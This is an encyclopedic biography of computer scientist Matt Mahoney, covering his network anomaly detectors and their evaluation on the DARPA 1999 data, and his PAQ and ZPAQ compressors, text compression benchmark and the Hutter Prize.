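# Matt Mahoney: network anomaly detection, data compression and writing on artificial intelligence

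## Education, teaching and career

Matthew V. Mahoney is a retired American computer scientist, known mainly for his work on lossless compression, which stores data in fewer bits so that a program can restore the original exactly. He started the PAQ series of compressors, designed the ZPAQ archive format, and runs a public benchmark that ranks compressors by how small they can make a billion bytes of Wikipedia text. His doctoral dissertation was on detecting attacks in network traffic. Since 1999 he has also argued that predicting text well is a test of artificial intelligence.

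Much of this biography relies on Mahoney's own account. *Matt Mahoney's Home Page* summarizes his career in three sentences: he earned a doctorate from the Florida Institute of Technology (Florida Tech) in 2003 and did some teaching there through 2009, then researched compression as a chief scientist at Ocarina Networks until 2015, then retired. The fullest list of his degrees is in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Matthew V. Mahoney*, an undated entry on him as a member of its advisory board. Whole sentences in the entry match Mahoney's university page with "I" changed to "he", so it is probably his account too. Some parts of the biography, including two of the degrees and the work for Ocarina, are better confirmed.

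### Degrees and a change of topic

Mahoney earned an associate degree from Cape Cod Community College in 1982 and a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering in 1984 from what is now the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. The Lifeboat Foundation lists three later degrees from Florida Tech: a master's in electrical engineering in 1988, a master's in computer science in 1998 and a doctorate in 2003.

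In his 1988 thesis, *Grid Logic*, Mahoney simulated a different layout for programmable logic devices, which are chips whose circuits the user chooses after manufacture by switching connections on or off. The usual design separates the blocks of logic and uses much of the chip for the wires and switches that carry signals between them. On his Florida Tech page, Mahoney describes logic elements, or neurons, that lie along the lines of a grid, with programmable connections at their ends and wherever two of them cross. Each element reaches across the chip, so routing takes no extra silicon. Mahoney concluded that this was more efficient than conventional devices. His conclusion came from a simulation rather than a working chip, and it is hard to check because he has no electronic copy of the thesis. He returned to neural networks in 2000, when he published a text compressor built around one.

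In his second master's thesis, Mahoney examined whether a search index could be spread across many networked machines instead of kept on one large server. In the same year, he and four co-authors published a class project that merged the results of several search engines and did better than the individual engines. His compressors later used a similar idea, combining the predictions of many imperfect models.

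In 1999 Mahoney planned to estimate the cost of natural language modeling for his doctorate. He later switched to intrusion detection, the problem of spotting attacks on computers and networks, "because it was funded," as he writes on the Florida Tech page without naming the funder. His dissertation, *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies in Network Traffic*, is 160 double-spaced pages long and combines a series of papers he had written from 2001 on, most of them with his supervisor, Philip Chan. Chan's list of former students, Florida Tech's *Alumni and Theses*, confirms both the 1998 master's thesis and the 2003 doctorate.

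Funding determined the topic of Mahoney's dissertation, but he also kept working on compression. According to the version history he maintained with his text benchmark, the first PAQ program dates from January 2001, the year of his first reports with Chan on network packets. PAQ6 followed on December 30, 2003, in the same year as his doctorate. He continued to work on anomaly detection after the degree, and in 2005 he and Chan published two papers on finding anomalies in time series, using data from NASA valves.

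### Teaching at Florida Tech

Mahoney was teaching at least two years before he finished his doctorate, although his home page could leave the impression that he started afterward. The page he kept for a C++ course on the university's server (Mahoney, 2005) has exam solutions for every spring and fall term from spring 2001 to spring 2005. The course was for students who already knew another programming language, and its official title, according to Mahoney's *CSE2050 Syllabus* (2002), was "Programming in a Second Language (C++)". Assignments included a file indexer, a calendar printer and a program that draws pictures out of text characters. Half of the grade for each program was for whether it worked, and half was for documentation and readability.

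In fall 2005 he taught assembly language, in which the programmer writes the processor's instructions one at a time. The Florida Tech (2005) course page also has a solution to a project from fall 2004, so he had probably taught the subject before. The course emphasized speed. Students had to compute digits of pi at least twice as fast as Mahoney's own C program, and the three fastest entries, timed on his 750 MHz home computer, earned extra credit. Another project required MMX instructions, which process several bytes at once and made Mahoney's sample solution run about three times faster. He was also using MMX in his research, and in February 2006, less than three months after the course ended, he released a version of PAQ whose neural network he had written in MMX assembly code.

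Mahoney was an adjunct instructor and, from fall 2006, taught introductory C++ as one of three or four instructors with parallel sections. The latest course page is from fall 2008 (Mahoney, 2008), and only his home page gives 2009 as the year his teaching ended.

### Ocarina Networks and Dell

Ocarina Networks, a company in San Jose, California, sold software for shrinking stored data, partly by deduplication, which means finding identical pieces of data on a storage system and keeping only one copy. eWeek's *Dell Acquires Dedupe Specialist Ocarina Networks* reported in July 2010 that Dell was buying the company, on undisclosed terms, to build the software into its EqualLogic storage products. Dell's *The Future of Deduplication…Round Two* said Ocarina appealed to Dell because other products cut every file into the same small chunks and looked for repeats, while Ocarina took account of the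 different structures of different file types. Mahoney had been doing something similar in PAQ, which has separate models for text, program code and several kinds of image.

The best evidence of what he did for the company is a US patent on which he is the only inventor, Mahoney's *Efficient data compression and decompression of numeric sequences* (2011). It covers long series of measurements, such as the readings of a seismograph. Older seismic formats store the difference between each reading and the one before, which is usually a small number and so takes less room. Mahoney's program predicts the next reading instead, bit by bit, with two models. One looks at the leading bits of earlier readings. The other uses an adaptive filter, which forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last *n* values:

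x̂(k+1) = w₀x(k) + w₁x(k−1) + … + wₙ₋₁x(k−n+1)

For each bit, the program combines the two models' predictions and then encodes the bit. The patent recommends combining them with the method used in PAQ, which was already free, open-source software. After encoding the last bit of a reading, the program measures the filter's error and shifts each weight in the direction that would have reduced it.

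Mahoney's teaching and his work at Ocarina very likely overlapped, although his home page places Ocarina after teaching. He filed a provisional patent application on May 21, 2008, and the full application exactly a year later. The patent office granted the patent to Ocarina in January 2011. He was still teaching introductory C++ in fall 2008, and the Lifeboat Foundation entry lists him as adjunct instructor and Ocarina's chief scientist at the same time. The Florida Tech alumni list gives Dell as his employer. The source for his departure in 2015 is his own statement.

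### The website and *Data Compression Explained*

Most of this work is available on Mahoney's site, mattmahoney.net, which holds his compression programs, the text benchmark, a free book on compression, and writing on the cost and social impact of artificial intelligence. Mahoney's *Data Compression Programs* offers most of the software as C++ source code with Windows executables, largely under the GPL, a license that lets anyone change a program and pass it on under the same terms. The page also records the work of hobbyists, with dates and names for the many versions of PAQ that other programmers wrote after Mahoney stopped maintaining it in 2007. He describes most of the programs as experiments whose techniques he later built into ZPAQ.

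The site grew out of his university pages. Mahoney last updated an old copy of the benchmark on Florida Tech's server on July 21, 2009, the year he stopped teaching. It has a notice that the page is no longer maintained and a link to the new address. His course pages remained on the university's server.

Mahoney wrote *Data Compression Explained* (2010) while working at Dell, which holds the copyright, dated 2010 to 2012. The book is for people who want to understand how compression works or to write a compressor. Readers need some programming and mathematics. The early chapters cover information theory, benchmarks and coding, with working source code and measured results for well over a hundred programs. The book was last updated in April 2013, and anyone may download and share it, provided they do not alter it or charge for it. Mahoney is also among a handful of people acknowledged in the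 preface to the *Handbook of Data Compression*, a standard reference from about the same time, for supplying information, reviewing sections and correcting errors.

### Why a good prediction gives a short code

The book divides compression into two jobs. A predictive model assigns a probability to each symbol that might come next, and a coder turns those probabilities into bits. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed that if the model gave probability *p* to the symbol that comes next, the best possible code uses −log₂(*p*) bits for it. A symbol with *p* = 1/2 takes 1 bit, and one with *p* = 1/16 takes 4 bits, just as it takes four binary digits to number sixteen equally likely choices.

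For a homework assignment in fall 2008, Mahoney's students had to count the words in a text. His sample output has 27,331 words, of which 1,642 are "the". A model that knew only these counts would give "the" a probability of about 1/17 and need roughly 4.1 bits to encode it each time. A word that occurs only once in the text would need 14.7 bits. A better model would also use the preceding words. "The" is much more likely after "in", and if the model raised its probability to 1/2 there, encoding it would take only 1 bit.

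The probability of a whole text is the product of the model's predictions for each symbol. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the bits needed for each symbol add up to the size of the compressed file. That size therefore measures how well the model predicted the text, and each symbol it gave a low probability adds many bits. The model can't avoid this by giving every symbol a high probability, since its probabilities at each step have to add up to 1.

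The ideal code length for a symbol is usually not a whole number of bits, which was a problem for the older Huffman codes, where every symbol gets a fixed string of binary digits. For ten equally likely digits, the example Mahoney uses, a Huffman code averages 3.4 bits per digit against an ideal of 3.32. If a program predicts one bit at a time, as PAQ does, Huffman coding of the individual bits saves nothing. Arithmetic coding avoids this problem by encoding the whole file as one number. It starts with the range from 0 to 1, narrows it for each symbol to a slice proportional to that symbol's probability, and finally writes a short binary fraction that falls inside the last slice. A symbol with probability 1/2 followed by one with probability 1/16 leaves a slice 1/32 wide, which takes about 5 bits to identify, matching the ideal of 1 + 4 bits. For a file of any length, the result need be no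 more than one bit over the ideal.

To recover the file, the decompressor runs the same model on the symbols it has already decoded, makes the same predictions, and finds which slice the number falls in. PAQ therefore takes as long to unpack a file as to pack it.

Because the coder is already this close to perfect, nearly all the room for improvement is in the model. Mahoney gives the example of pi. A model that treats its digits as random needs 415,241 bytes to encode the first million, and no coder can do better with those predictions. Yet programs as short as 52 bytes can compute pi. No general procedure exists for finding such a shortcut, or even for determining whether there is one, so Mahoney considers modeling partly an art and partly a problem for artificial intelligence. The same probabilities can also be used to detect anomalies. Data that takes very many bits to encode with a trained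 model is unlike the data the model was trained on, and in network traffic that can be a sign of an attack.

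## Detecting network attacks as anomalies

Much of the research on intrusion detection in the early 2000s dealt with signatures, patterns that identify a known attack. As Chan, Mahoney and Arshad pointed out in *A Machine Learning Approach to Anomaly Detection* (2003), a signature system cannot detect a new attack. There is not always time to write a new signature, either. The SQL Sapphire worm of 2003 infected 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. Mahoney and his supervisor, Philip Chan, used anomaly detection instead. Their programs learned what normal traffic looked like and raised an alarm when traffic departed from it.

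Other anomaly detectors already existed, but most of them watched only addresses and port numbers, which show who is connecting to which service. Mahoney lists four contributions in the abstract of his dissertation, *A Machine Learning Approach to Detecting Attacks by Identifying Anomalies* (2003):

- modeling network protocols, from the Ethernet level up to web and mail commands, as well as users' behavior;
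- estimating the probability of an event from the time since it last happened, and not just from its average frequency;
- an algorithm that learns rules for normal traffic from attack-free data;
- an extension for networks where no attack-free data is available.

Mahoney modeled protocols because many attacks exploit bugs that only unusual input can trigger. Programmers would soon find and fix a bug that ordinary traffic set off. In a "teardrop" attack, for example, the attacker sends a packet in overlapping fragments, and some operating systems of the 1990s crashed when they tried to reassemble it. A detector that checks only addresses and ports could easily miss this attack, but fragments are normally rare, so a detector that also checks for them has a good chance of catching it.

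### How PHAD scores a packet

PHAD (Packet Header Anomaly Detector), from 2001, examines 33 fields in the headers of packets, the small units in which networks carry data. During training it records the values that each field takes. Afterward, a familiar value scores zero and a new one scores

score = t × n / r

where *t* is the time since the field's last anomaly, *n* is the number of training packets that had the field, and *r* is the number of distinct values seen in training. The first appearance of a value in training counts as an anomaly when measuring *t*. For fields with many values, PHAD saves memory by merging them into at most 32 ranges, so *r* is really the number of times it had to add something to its list.

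Suppose a field appeared in 10,000 of PHAD's training packets and has had no anomaly for 100 seconds. If the field took only 2 values in training, a third value scores 100 × 10,000 / 2 = 500,000. If it took 1,000 values, a new value scores only 1,000, because new values are routine in a field that keeps changing.

The score is the inverse of an estimated probability, and part of the estimate comes from data compression. PPMC, a method for predicting text, uses *r*/*n* as the chance that the next symbol will be new. Mahoney multiplied this by 1/*t*, so that a new value is less surprising if another new value has just appeared.

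Mahoney added the time factor because network traffic is bursty. Busy and quiet periods can last for a fraction of a second or for months, so even a long recording may not give a reliable average rate. His example is a series of sixteen 0s followed by four 1s. Based on frequency, the chance of another 1 is 4/20. If each value is weighted by the inverse of the time since it last appeared, the chance is 5/6, which is more plausible if events come in runs. His PAQ compressors also favor recent data.

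The same factor prevents floods of alarms. If PHAD trains on those twenty values and then sees 0, 1, 2, 2 and 3, the first 2 scores 60, while the second 2 and the 3 score 10 each. A fast port scan, in which an attacker tries one port after another, would therefore produce one prominent alarm instead of hundreds.

When several fields in a packet are anomalous, PHAD adds their scores. Mahoney acknowledges that adding inverse probabilities has no theoretical justification. Multiplying them would be correct if the fields were independent, but he chose addition because it worked better in his experiments.

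### ALAD, LERAD and NETAD

PHAD cannot read the commands inside a web or mail request. ALAD (Application Layer Anomaly Detector) can, because it reassembles the packets sent to a server into complete TCP connections, the two-way sessions that carry most web and mail traffic. It also has conditional rules, such as which client addresses are normal for a particular server. Unfamiliar addresses are expected at a public web server, but not at one that requires a password. ALAD detected an email flood called "mailbomb" because the attacking program wrote the command "mail" in lower case, while the normal mail programs used capitals.

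Mahoney chose ALAD's types of rule by hand. LERAD (Learning Rules for Anomaly Detection) finds its own by looking for what random pairs of training connections have in common. Two web requests might both go to port 80 and begin with GET, which suggests the rule "if the port is 80, the first word is GET". LERAD drops rules that better ones make redundant, then runs the rest through all the training data to collect every value they should allow. If new values still appear for a rule in the last tenth of the data, LERAD discards it, since it would probably keep raising false alarms. A typical run starts with 1,000 to 1,200 candidate rules and keeps 55 to 70.

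NETAD (Network Traffic Anomaly Detector) goes back to examining single packets. It first filters out 98% to 99% of the traffic, keeping mostly the beginnings of incoming requests, and then treats each of the first 48 bytes of a packet as a field. Unlike the other three, it scores rare values as well as new ones. The score rises with the time since the value last appeared and falls with how often it has appeared. This helps when the training data may contain attacks, because NETAD can still flag a rare value that it saw in training, whereas PHAD would treat it as normal.

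### The DARPA test

Mahoney tested all four programs on data that MIT's Lincoln Laboratory produced in 1999 for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which also funded his dissertation. Because real traffic contains private email and passwords, the laboratory simulated an Air Force base. It attacked four real computers, running SunOS, Solaris, Linux and Windows NT, mostly with published attack programs. Traffic generators imitated hundreds of other machines and their users.

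The data covers five weeks. Two weeks are free of attacks, one has labeled examples of attacks, and the last two are used for testing and contain 201 attacks of 58 types. An alarm counts as a detection if it identifies the right target and falls within 60 seconds of the attack. The usual limit is 100 false alarms, or 10 a day. Eight organizations entered 18 systems in the original evaluation, and the best four detected 40% to 55% of the attacks they were designed to find.

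After training on one attack-free week, PHAD detected 54 of the 201 attacks, ALAD 60, LERAD an average of 117 and NETAD 132. Some of the 201 left no trace in the traffic Mahoney used, and others, such as a logged-in user taking over the machine, are hard to detect from the network. NETAD detected 111 of the remaining 148, or 75%, at 10 false alarms a day, which is the dissertation's main result.

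Mahoney does not claim to have beaten the 1999 entrants, because he had seen the test attacks when he built his systems and they had not. For example, to choose ALAD's rules, he tried all 2,047 combinations of 11 types of rule on the test weeks and started from the best one. Clean training data also mattered a great deal. NETAD's detections fell from 132 to 76 when it had to learn as it went along from the test weeks, which included attacks.

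### Artifacts in the simulated traffic

The abstract calls the 75% figure "misleading" because the detectors were partly responding to flaws in the simulation. One of the clearest flaws was in the time-to-live field, a counter that each router lowers by one so that lost packets do not circulate forever. An early version of PHAD detected 72 attacks, more of them through this field than through any other, although most attacks should not affect it.

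Mahoney and Chan explain why in *An Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory Evaluation Data* (2003). The attack packets had time-to-live values one lower than those of normal traffic. The laboratory had generated attacks and background traffic on different physical machines, even when both were supposed to come from the same address, and the attacking machine was probably one router farther from the recording point. Because PHAD was detecting the layout of the laboratory, Mahoney removed the time-to-live field, which reduced the count to 54.

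To show how easy the data was, the two wrote a detector that "could not possibly work". SAD (Simple Anomaly Detector) checks one byte of each packet that opens a connection and raises an alarm if that value did not appear in training. Using only the third byte of the sender's address, SAD detected 79 of the 177 attacks visible in the traffic, or 45%, with 43 false alarms. That result would have put it among the top systems in 1999.

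John McHugh complained in 2000 that nobody had checked whether the simulated traffic would produce as many false alarms as real traffic. Mahoney and Chan compared the simulation with real traffic by recording 100 million packets at the main server of Florida Tech's computer science department over ten weeks in fall 2002. The simulation was much too regular. Its incoming connections came from only 29 addresses, half of which appeared within the first 0.1% of the traffic. The university server had connections from 24,924 addresses, and more than half of those first appeared in the second half of the recording. The time-to-live field had 9 values in the simulation and 177 at the server. Real traffic was also full of harmless mistakes, such as bad checksums and a web header spelled "Connnection".

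This regularity helped anomaly detectors. Normal traffic rarely contained anything new, so they raised few false alarms, and almost any outside attacker stood out because its address was unfamiliar. About half of the detections by ALAD, LERAD and NETAD came from unfamiliar addresses. Many were attacks on public web and mail servers, where a real detector would see new addresses all the time.

### Mixing in real traffic

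Building a new data set would have been expensive, so Mahoney and Chan kept the attacks and added real background traffic, one hour for each hour of simulation. They shifted the timestamps to make the university server appear to be part of the Air Force base. They could leave the simulated background in because mixing a source that has 29 addresses with one that has thousands still gives thousands, so the detectors learn a realistic value of *r*.

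This works only if the detectors cannot model the two kinds of traffic separately. Mahoney therefore removed NETAD's rules for telnet and FTP, older services for remote login and file transfer, because the university server had no telnet traffic and very little FTP.

He and Chan also judged whether each detection was legitimate, meaning that the anomaly was related to the attack. A forged sender address counted, but an unfamiliar address at a public web server did not. They call these guidelines "somewhat subjective". The table gives their results, out of 177 attacks and at 100 false alarms, for the most representative of three mixtures. The simulated figures differ from the earlier ones because the data and the programs had changed.

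| Detector | Simulated: detected | Simulated: legitimate | Mixed: detected | Mixed: legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHAD | 51 | 31 | 23 | 19 |
| ALAD | 47 | 16 | 12 | 10 |
| LERAD | 87 | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| NETAD | 128 | 61 | 41 | 27 |

SPADE, a detector that Mahoney and Chan did not write, dropped from six detections to one in the mode that uses client addresses, even with 200 false alarms allowed. SAD's best byte no longer detected anything.

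The best evidence that mixing removed artifacts comes from attacks in which a logged-in user takes over the machine. NETAD detected 16 of 27 in the simulated data, although such attacks should leave little for it to detect. It detected none in the mixed data. But its total of legitimate detections also fell by more than half. Some of that loss may be due to the extra background traffic, which produced more false alarms and so pushed real detections below the cutoff.

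From the mixed data, Mahoney concluded that he could realistically expect to detect 30% of the attacks at 10 false alarms a day. That figure is for LERAD and NETAD combined, which detected 44 of 148 attacks. NETAD alone detected 41, or 28%, which is the fair figure to compare with its original 75%. At 50 false alarms a day, it detected 47%.

These estimates are also uncertain. They come from a single server, whose traffic contained at least 33 suspicious web requests, and the modified programs had lost some useful rules, so the true rate could be higher. It could also be lower, since NETAD's 27 legitimate detections are only 18% of the 148 attacks. Other researchers cannot repeat the test exactly, because the university recording was not published for privacy reasons.

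Mahoney never tried the detectors on a live network. He thought they might still help an administrator search through gigabytes of recorded traffic after an attack. An alarm would not show whether an odd packet was hostile, so the administrator would have to know the protocols well. On the page where he released the code, Mahoney warns, "These are NOT intrusion detection systems."

The DARPA data remained popular despite its flaws because there were few public alternatives. The KDD Cup, a machine-learning contest, used the 1998 version in 1999, and many more researchers later tested their algorithms on it. Mahoney and Chan expected that version to have the same problems because the laboratory had generated it in the same way.

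*Analysis of the 1999 DARPA/Lincoln Laboratory IDS Evaluation Data with NetADHICT* (Brown, Cowperthwaite and colleagues, 2009) describes another defect. Brown and colleagues' tool, NetADHICT, sorts packets into a tree by short strings of bytes at fixed positions, and updates the tree every ten minutes. The tree changed gradually on the real networks they had studied, but on the DARPA data it could look completely different from one update to the next, as bursts of traffic created new branches and then left them empty. In one case the traffic dropped from 2,843 packets in ten minutes to 350 in the next ten. The simulated traffic was too erratic over time, as well as too uniform in its contents. Brown and colleagues studied the recordings rather than any detector, so it is unclear how much this affected scores that depend on timing, like PHAD's.

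## The PAQ and ZPAQ compressors and the text benchmark

Like his anomaly detectors, Mahoney's compressors estimate how likely the next event is and give extra weight to recent data. But a compressor has no training period, so it has to start predicting at the first bit of a new file and learn as it goes.

Around 2000, the best general-purpose compressors used PPM (prediction by partial match), which finds earlier places in the file where the last few characters also occurred and counts which characters came next. PPM tries long matches first and falls back on shorter ones. In *Adaptive Weighing of Context Models for Lossless Data Compression*, Mahoney (2005) points out that PPM can only use an unbroken run of the most recent characters as context. In an image, the best clue to a pixel may be the pixel directly above it, which is a whole row back in the file. His alternative was context mixing,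 in which many models each look at a different part of the preceding data and the program combines their predictions.

### From P5 to PAQ6

Mahoney's first attempts, P5, P6 and P12, date from May 2000. Each is a neural network with no hidden layer, so its inputs connect directly to one output, the probability that the next bit is a 1. P12 has about 4 million inputs, but only a few are active at a time. The program selects them using the last one to four characters and the current and previous words. In 2000 neural networks were usually far too slow for compression, and Mahoney wrote in *The PAQ Data Compression Programs* that these three were the only ones he knew of that were fast enough for practical use.

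PAQ1 dropped the neural network. It probably dates from January 2002, the date on Mahoney's PAQ page and in his 2005 report, although the history on his benchmark page gives January 2001. It has eight models that use the last zero to seven bytes, two that use whole words, two for data laid out in rows, and one that finds the most recent long match and predicts whatever followed it.

For each context, most of these models keep counts *n₀* and *n₁* of the 0s and 1s that have followed it. When a bit arrives, PAQ1 adds one to that bit's count and, if the opposite count is above 2, discards about half of the excess over 2. After ten 0s and then five 1s, plain counting gives a 1/3 chance that the next bit is a 1, while PAQ1's counts of 2 and 5 give 5/7. Mahoney chose this rule as a compromise between relying on the whole history and relying only on the latest run.

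PAQ1 then multiplies each model's counts by a weight and adds them up:

S₀ = Σ wᵢn₀ᵢ, S₁ = Σ wᵢn₁ᵢ, p = S₁ / (S₀ + S₁)

where *p* is the probability of a 1. (A tiny constant added to both sums keeps *p* from reaching 0 or 1.) A model with large counts has more influence than one that has seen its context only once or twice. The weights in PAQ1 were fixed. Mahoney gave the model that looks at *n* bytes a weight of (*n* + 1)², so the seven-byte model counted 64 times as much as the one with no context.

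Serge Osnach added a correction stage called secondary symbol estimation in May 2003, and Mahoney adopted the result as PAQ2. The stage is a table that uses the mixed probability and a little context to produce a better probability. If the mixer repeatedly predicts a 1 with 90% probability in situations where a 1 occurs only 80% of the time, the table adjusts its output toward 80%. This made the compressed test files 2% smaller. Osnach also wrote models that skip some of the preceding bytes, which help with binary data.

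In PAQ4, from October 2003, Mahoney let the program learn its weights. After each bit *x*, it adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made that bit cheaper to encode:

wᵢ ← max(0, wᵢ + (x − p)(S·n₁ᵢ − S₁·nᵢ) / (S₀S₁))

Here *S* is S₀ + S₁ and *nᵢ* is the model's total count. Suppose one model has counted one 0 and nine 1s, so it predicts a 1 with probability 0.9, and another has counted two 0s and three 1s, so it predicts a 1 with probability 0.6. With weights of 1 and 0.5, S₀ is 2 and S₁ is 10.5, so the mixed probability of a 1 is 0.84. If the bit is a 1, the first weight rises to about 1.06 and the second drops to about 0.39, because the second model gave the 1 a lower probability than the mixture did.

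PAQ4 keeps eight sets of weights and selects one based on the previous byte, so it can weight the models differently for different kinds of data. PAQ5 and PAQ6, both from December 2003, kept this method and added models for sound, color images, faxes and Intel program code.

### Neural mixing in PAQ7 and PAQ8

Mahoney returned to neural networks in PAQ7, a complete rewrite that he released in December 2005. This time the network's inputs were the predictions of the other models. It combines them by the formula

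p = squash(Σ wᵢ · stretch(pᵢ)), where stretch(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

and squash is the inverse, 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). Stretching turns a probability of 0.5 into 0, so a model with no opinion has no effect on the result. It also spreads out probabilities near 0 and 1. The step from 0.5 to 0.6 is worth 0.41, and the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is worth 2.3.

With the same two predictions and weights as before, the stretched values are 2.197 and 0.405. The weighted sum is 2.197 + 0.203 = 2.4, and squashing it gives a probability of about 0.917. Encoding a 1 would then take 0.125 bits, and encoding a 0 would take 3.59. The combined probability is higher than either prediction, which is impossible with an average but makes sense if the two models have separate reasons for expecting a 1.

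After coding the bit, the program changes each weight by

rate × stretch(pᵢ) × (bit − p)

which is again a step in the direction that reduces the coding cost. At a rate of 0.01, a 1 would raise the first weight by only 0.002, because the mixer was nearly right. A 0 would lower it by 0.02. The rule also differs from PAQ6's in how it treats the weaker model. If the bit is a 1, both weights rise, since both models leaned the right way.

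The effect of neural mixing alone is hard to judge because so much else changed in the rewrite. PAQ7 compressed about as well as PAQAR, the strongest descendant of PAQ6 that did not use a dictionary, and ran three times faster.

PAQ8 followed in 2006 with better models. PAQ8F, released that February, added indirect contexts, among other things. If a file has contained AB, AC, AB, AC and AB, and the next character is another A, an ordinary model favors B because B has followed A more often than C has. PAQ8F also uses the order of the characters that followed A. The last three were B, C, B, and C came next the last time that sequence occurred, so PAQ8F predicts C.

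Byron Knoll and Nando de Freitas analyzed PAQ8 in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Predictive Coding with PAQ8* (2011). They described its mixer as a kind of mixture of experts, in which the context determines how much weight each predictor gets. They improved compression slightly by using a Kalman filter, a more elaborate method, to update the weights. They also used PAQ8 to classify documents and play rock-paper-scissors. They could not find an intuitive statistical explanation for some parts of PAQ8, which its developers had tuned by trial and error.

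### Results on the Calgary corpus

For most of this period the standard test was the Calgary corpus, 14 files of text, program code and other data totaling 3,141,622 bytes. The table gives Mahoney's results with all the files compressed together. The PAQ sizes include an archive header of less than 200 bytes.

| Program | Released | Compressed size (bytes) | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 1990s | 1,021,863 | 2 |
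| P12 | May 2000 | 831,341 | 39 |
| PAQ1 | January 2002 | 716,704 | 68 |
| PAQ4 | October 2003 | 672,134 | 222 |
| PAQ6 | December 2003 | 648,892 | 636 |
| PAQ7 | December 2005 | 611,684 | 740 |
| PAQ8L | March 2007 | 594,857 | 1,872 |

PAQ8L compresses files to 42% smaller than gzip does, but takes about 900 times as long. The times are for a 750 MHz computer; Mahoney ran PAQ7 and PAQ8L on a faster one and scaled the results. Memory use also grew, from 16 MB for P12 to 837 MB for PAQ8L. With these time and memory requirements, PAQ was never a practical replacement for gzip.

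In January 2004 Mahoney won the Calgary Challenge, a contest with small cash prizes that Leonid Broukhis had run since 1996. His entry was 645,667 bytes, including the decompression program, and used a variant of PAQ6 with separate settings for text, the fax image and other binary files. Less than three months later, in April, Alexander Rhatushnyak beat the record with a modified PAQ, and by 2010 he had reduced the total to 580,170 bytes.

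Rhatushnyak was one of many programmers who improved PAQ after Mahoney released PAQ6 as open source. In 2004 his PAQAR series added many more models and became the first PAQ version to lead the Maximum Compression benchmark. Przemyslaw Skibinski wrote a preprocessor that replaces English words with codes of one to three bytes. Berto Destasio tuned the models, Fabio Buffoni and Jason Schmidt made the programs faster, and David Scott improved the arithmetic coder. Later, Jan Ondrus wrote better models for JPEG images and Bill Pettis improved the general ones.

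Some of this work was specific to the test files. PAQAR 4.0 had 34 contexts for fax images, and the Calgary corpus has one fax. Context mixing also did well on data its developers could not tune for. In November 2005, context-mixing programs led on 13 of the 16 data sets in the Squeeze Chart benchmark, whose author kept most of the files private. WinRK, a commercial program whose author, Malcolm Taylor, had written his own version of PAQ's method, led on six of those 13.

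### ZPAQ

The decompressor has to repeat the compressor's predictions, so nearly every improvement to a model left the new version of PAQ unable to read old files. Mahoney warned users that they needed the same version to get their files back. PAQ8H, from March 2006, was already the 78th version since P5.

ZPAQ, which Mahoney introduced in 2009, stores the decoding instructions in the archive. The header lists the predictors and mixers the model uses and how they connect. It also includes a short program, in a language called ZPAQL, that computes their contexts. A second program can undo any changes the compressor made to the data before compressing it, such as replacing words with codes. The decompressor builds the model from these instructions, so users don't need a new decompressor when a developer introduces a new model.

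Users can also choose a model by speed. One early ZPAQ model compressed enwik8, the first 100 million bytes of the Wikipedia file used in Mahoney's benchmark, to 33.5 million bytes in 41 seconds. Another compressed it to 19.0 million bytes in 11 minutes. This second result was 6% larger than PAQ8L's but took about a twentieth of the time.

In 2012 Mahoney turned ZPAQ into a backup program. It splits files into fragments averaging about 64 KB, at points that depend on the files' contents, so inserting a sentence near the start of a long document changes only a fragment or two. It then uses deduplication, Ocarina's specialty, to store only the fragments that the archive does not already have. Each backup adds to the end of the archive and leaves the earlier data unchanged. The archive therefore keeps growing, but a user can restore files as they were on any previous backup date.

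Mahoney's last release of ZPAQ, version 7.15, is from August 2016. Franco Corbelli has since developed a fork called zpaqfranz, which adds stronger integrity checks and other backup features. Mahoney put the core library, LIBZPAQ, in the public domain, so other programmers can build it into their software without the conditions of the GPL.

### The Large Text Compression Benchmark

Mahoney started the benchmark in May 2006 to encourage research on artificial intelligence and language processing. The test file, enwik9, is the first billion bytes of an English Wikipedia text dump from March 2006, and is more than 300 times the size of the Calgary corpus.

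A program's score is the size of the compressed file plus the size of a zip archive containing the decompressor and anything else it needs, such as a dictionary. If the decompressor weren't counted, a contestant could store all of enwik9 in it and submit an empty compressed file. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* sets no limit on time, memory or disk space. A program may be designed for enwik9 and fail on every other file, but anyone must be able to download and test it for free. Mahoney has tested many of the programs himself, but he does not verify all the results that other people send in.

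The table shows some results from Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* as of March 25, 2026. The times were measured on different machines, some with powerful graphics processors.

| Program | Method | Total size (bytes) | Bits per character | Time to decompress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nncp | Transformer | 107,261,318 | 0.86 | 2.8 days |
| cmix | Context mixing with a neural network | 108,244,767 | 0.87 | 7.4 days |
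| fx2-cmix | Context mixing, based on cmix | 110,351,665 | 0.88 | 3.1 days |
| paq8px | Context mixing | 125,099,359 | 1.00 | 3.4 days |
| zpaq | Context mixing | 142,257,365 | 1.14 | 4.1 hours |
| gzip | Replaces repeated strings | 322,630,796 | 2.58 | 17 seconds |

These standings are now out of date. On September 7, 2026, Tommy He of Tufa Labs submitted a program that compressed enwik9 to 105,388,353 bytes. *tufazip* (He, 2026) reports that it placed second. *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer* (Downing, 2026) reports that by November 21 a dozen programs could beat it, all of them hybrids that combine a neural network with other methods.

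### The Hutter Prize

In August 2006 the AI researcher Marcus Hutter launched the Hutter Prize, which paid people to improve on Mahoney's results. The prize originally used the enwik8 file, and the baseline was Mahoney's PAQ8F, which compressed it to 18,324,887 bytes. Mahoney's benchmark site hosted the prize's rules for the first two weeks. He has served on the prize committee and tested several entries on his laptop, including one that ran for 60 hours. The FAQ for the prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* recommends his book to new contestants.

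Rhatushnyak won all four awards for enwik8, in 2006, 2007, 2009 and 2017, with programs from the PAQ family. He reduced the total to 15,284,944 bytes, 17% below Mahoney's baseline, and earned €8,847. In 2020 Hutter switched to enwik9 and raised the fund to €500,000. A winner must beat the record by at least 1% and receives about the same percentage of the fund. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll improved the record by 1.59% with fx2-cmix in 2024 and earned €7,950, according to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*.

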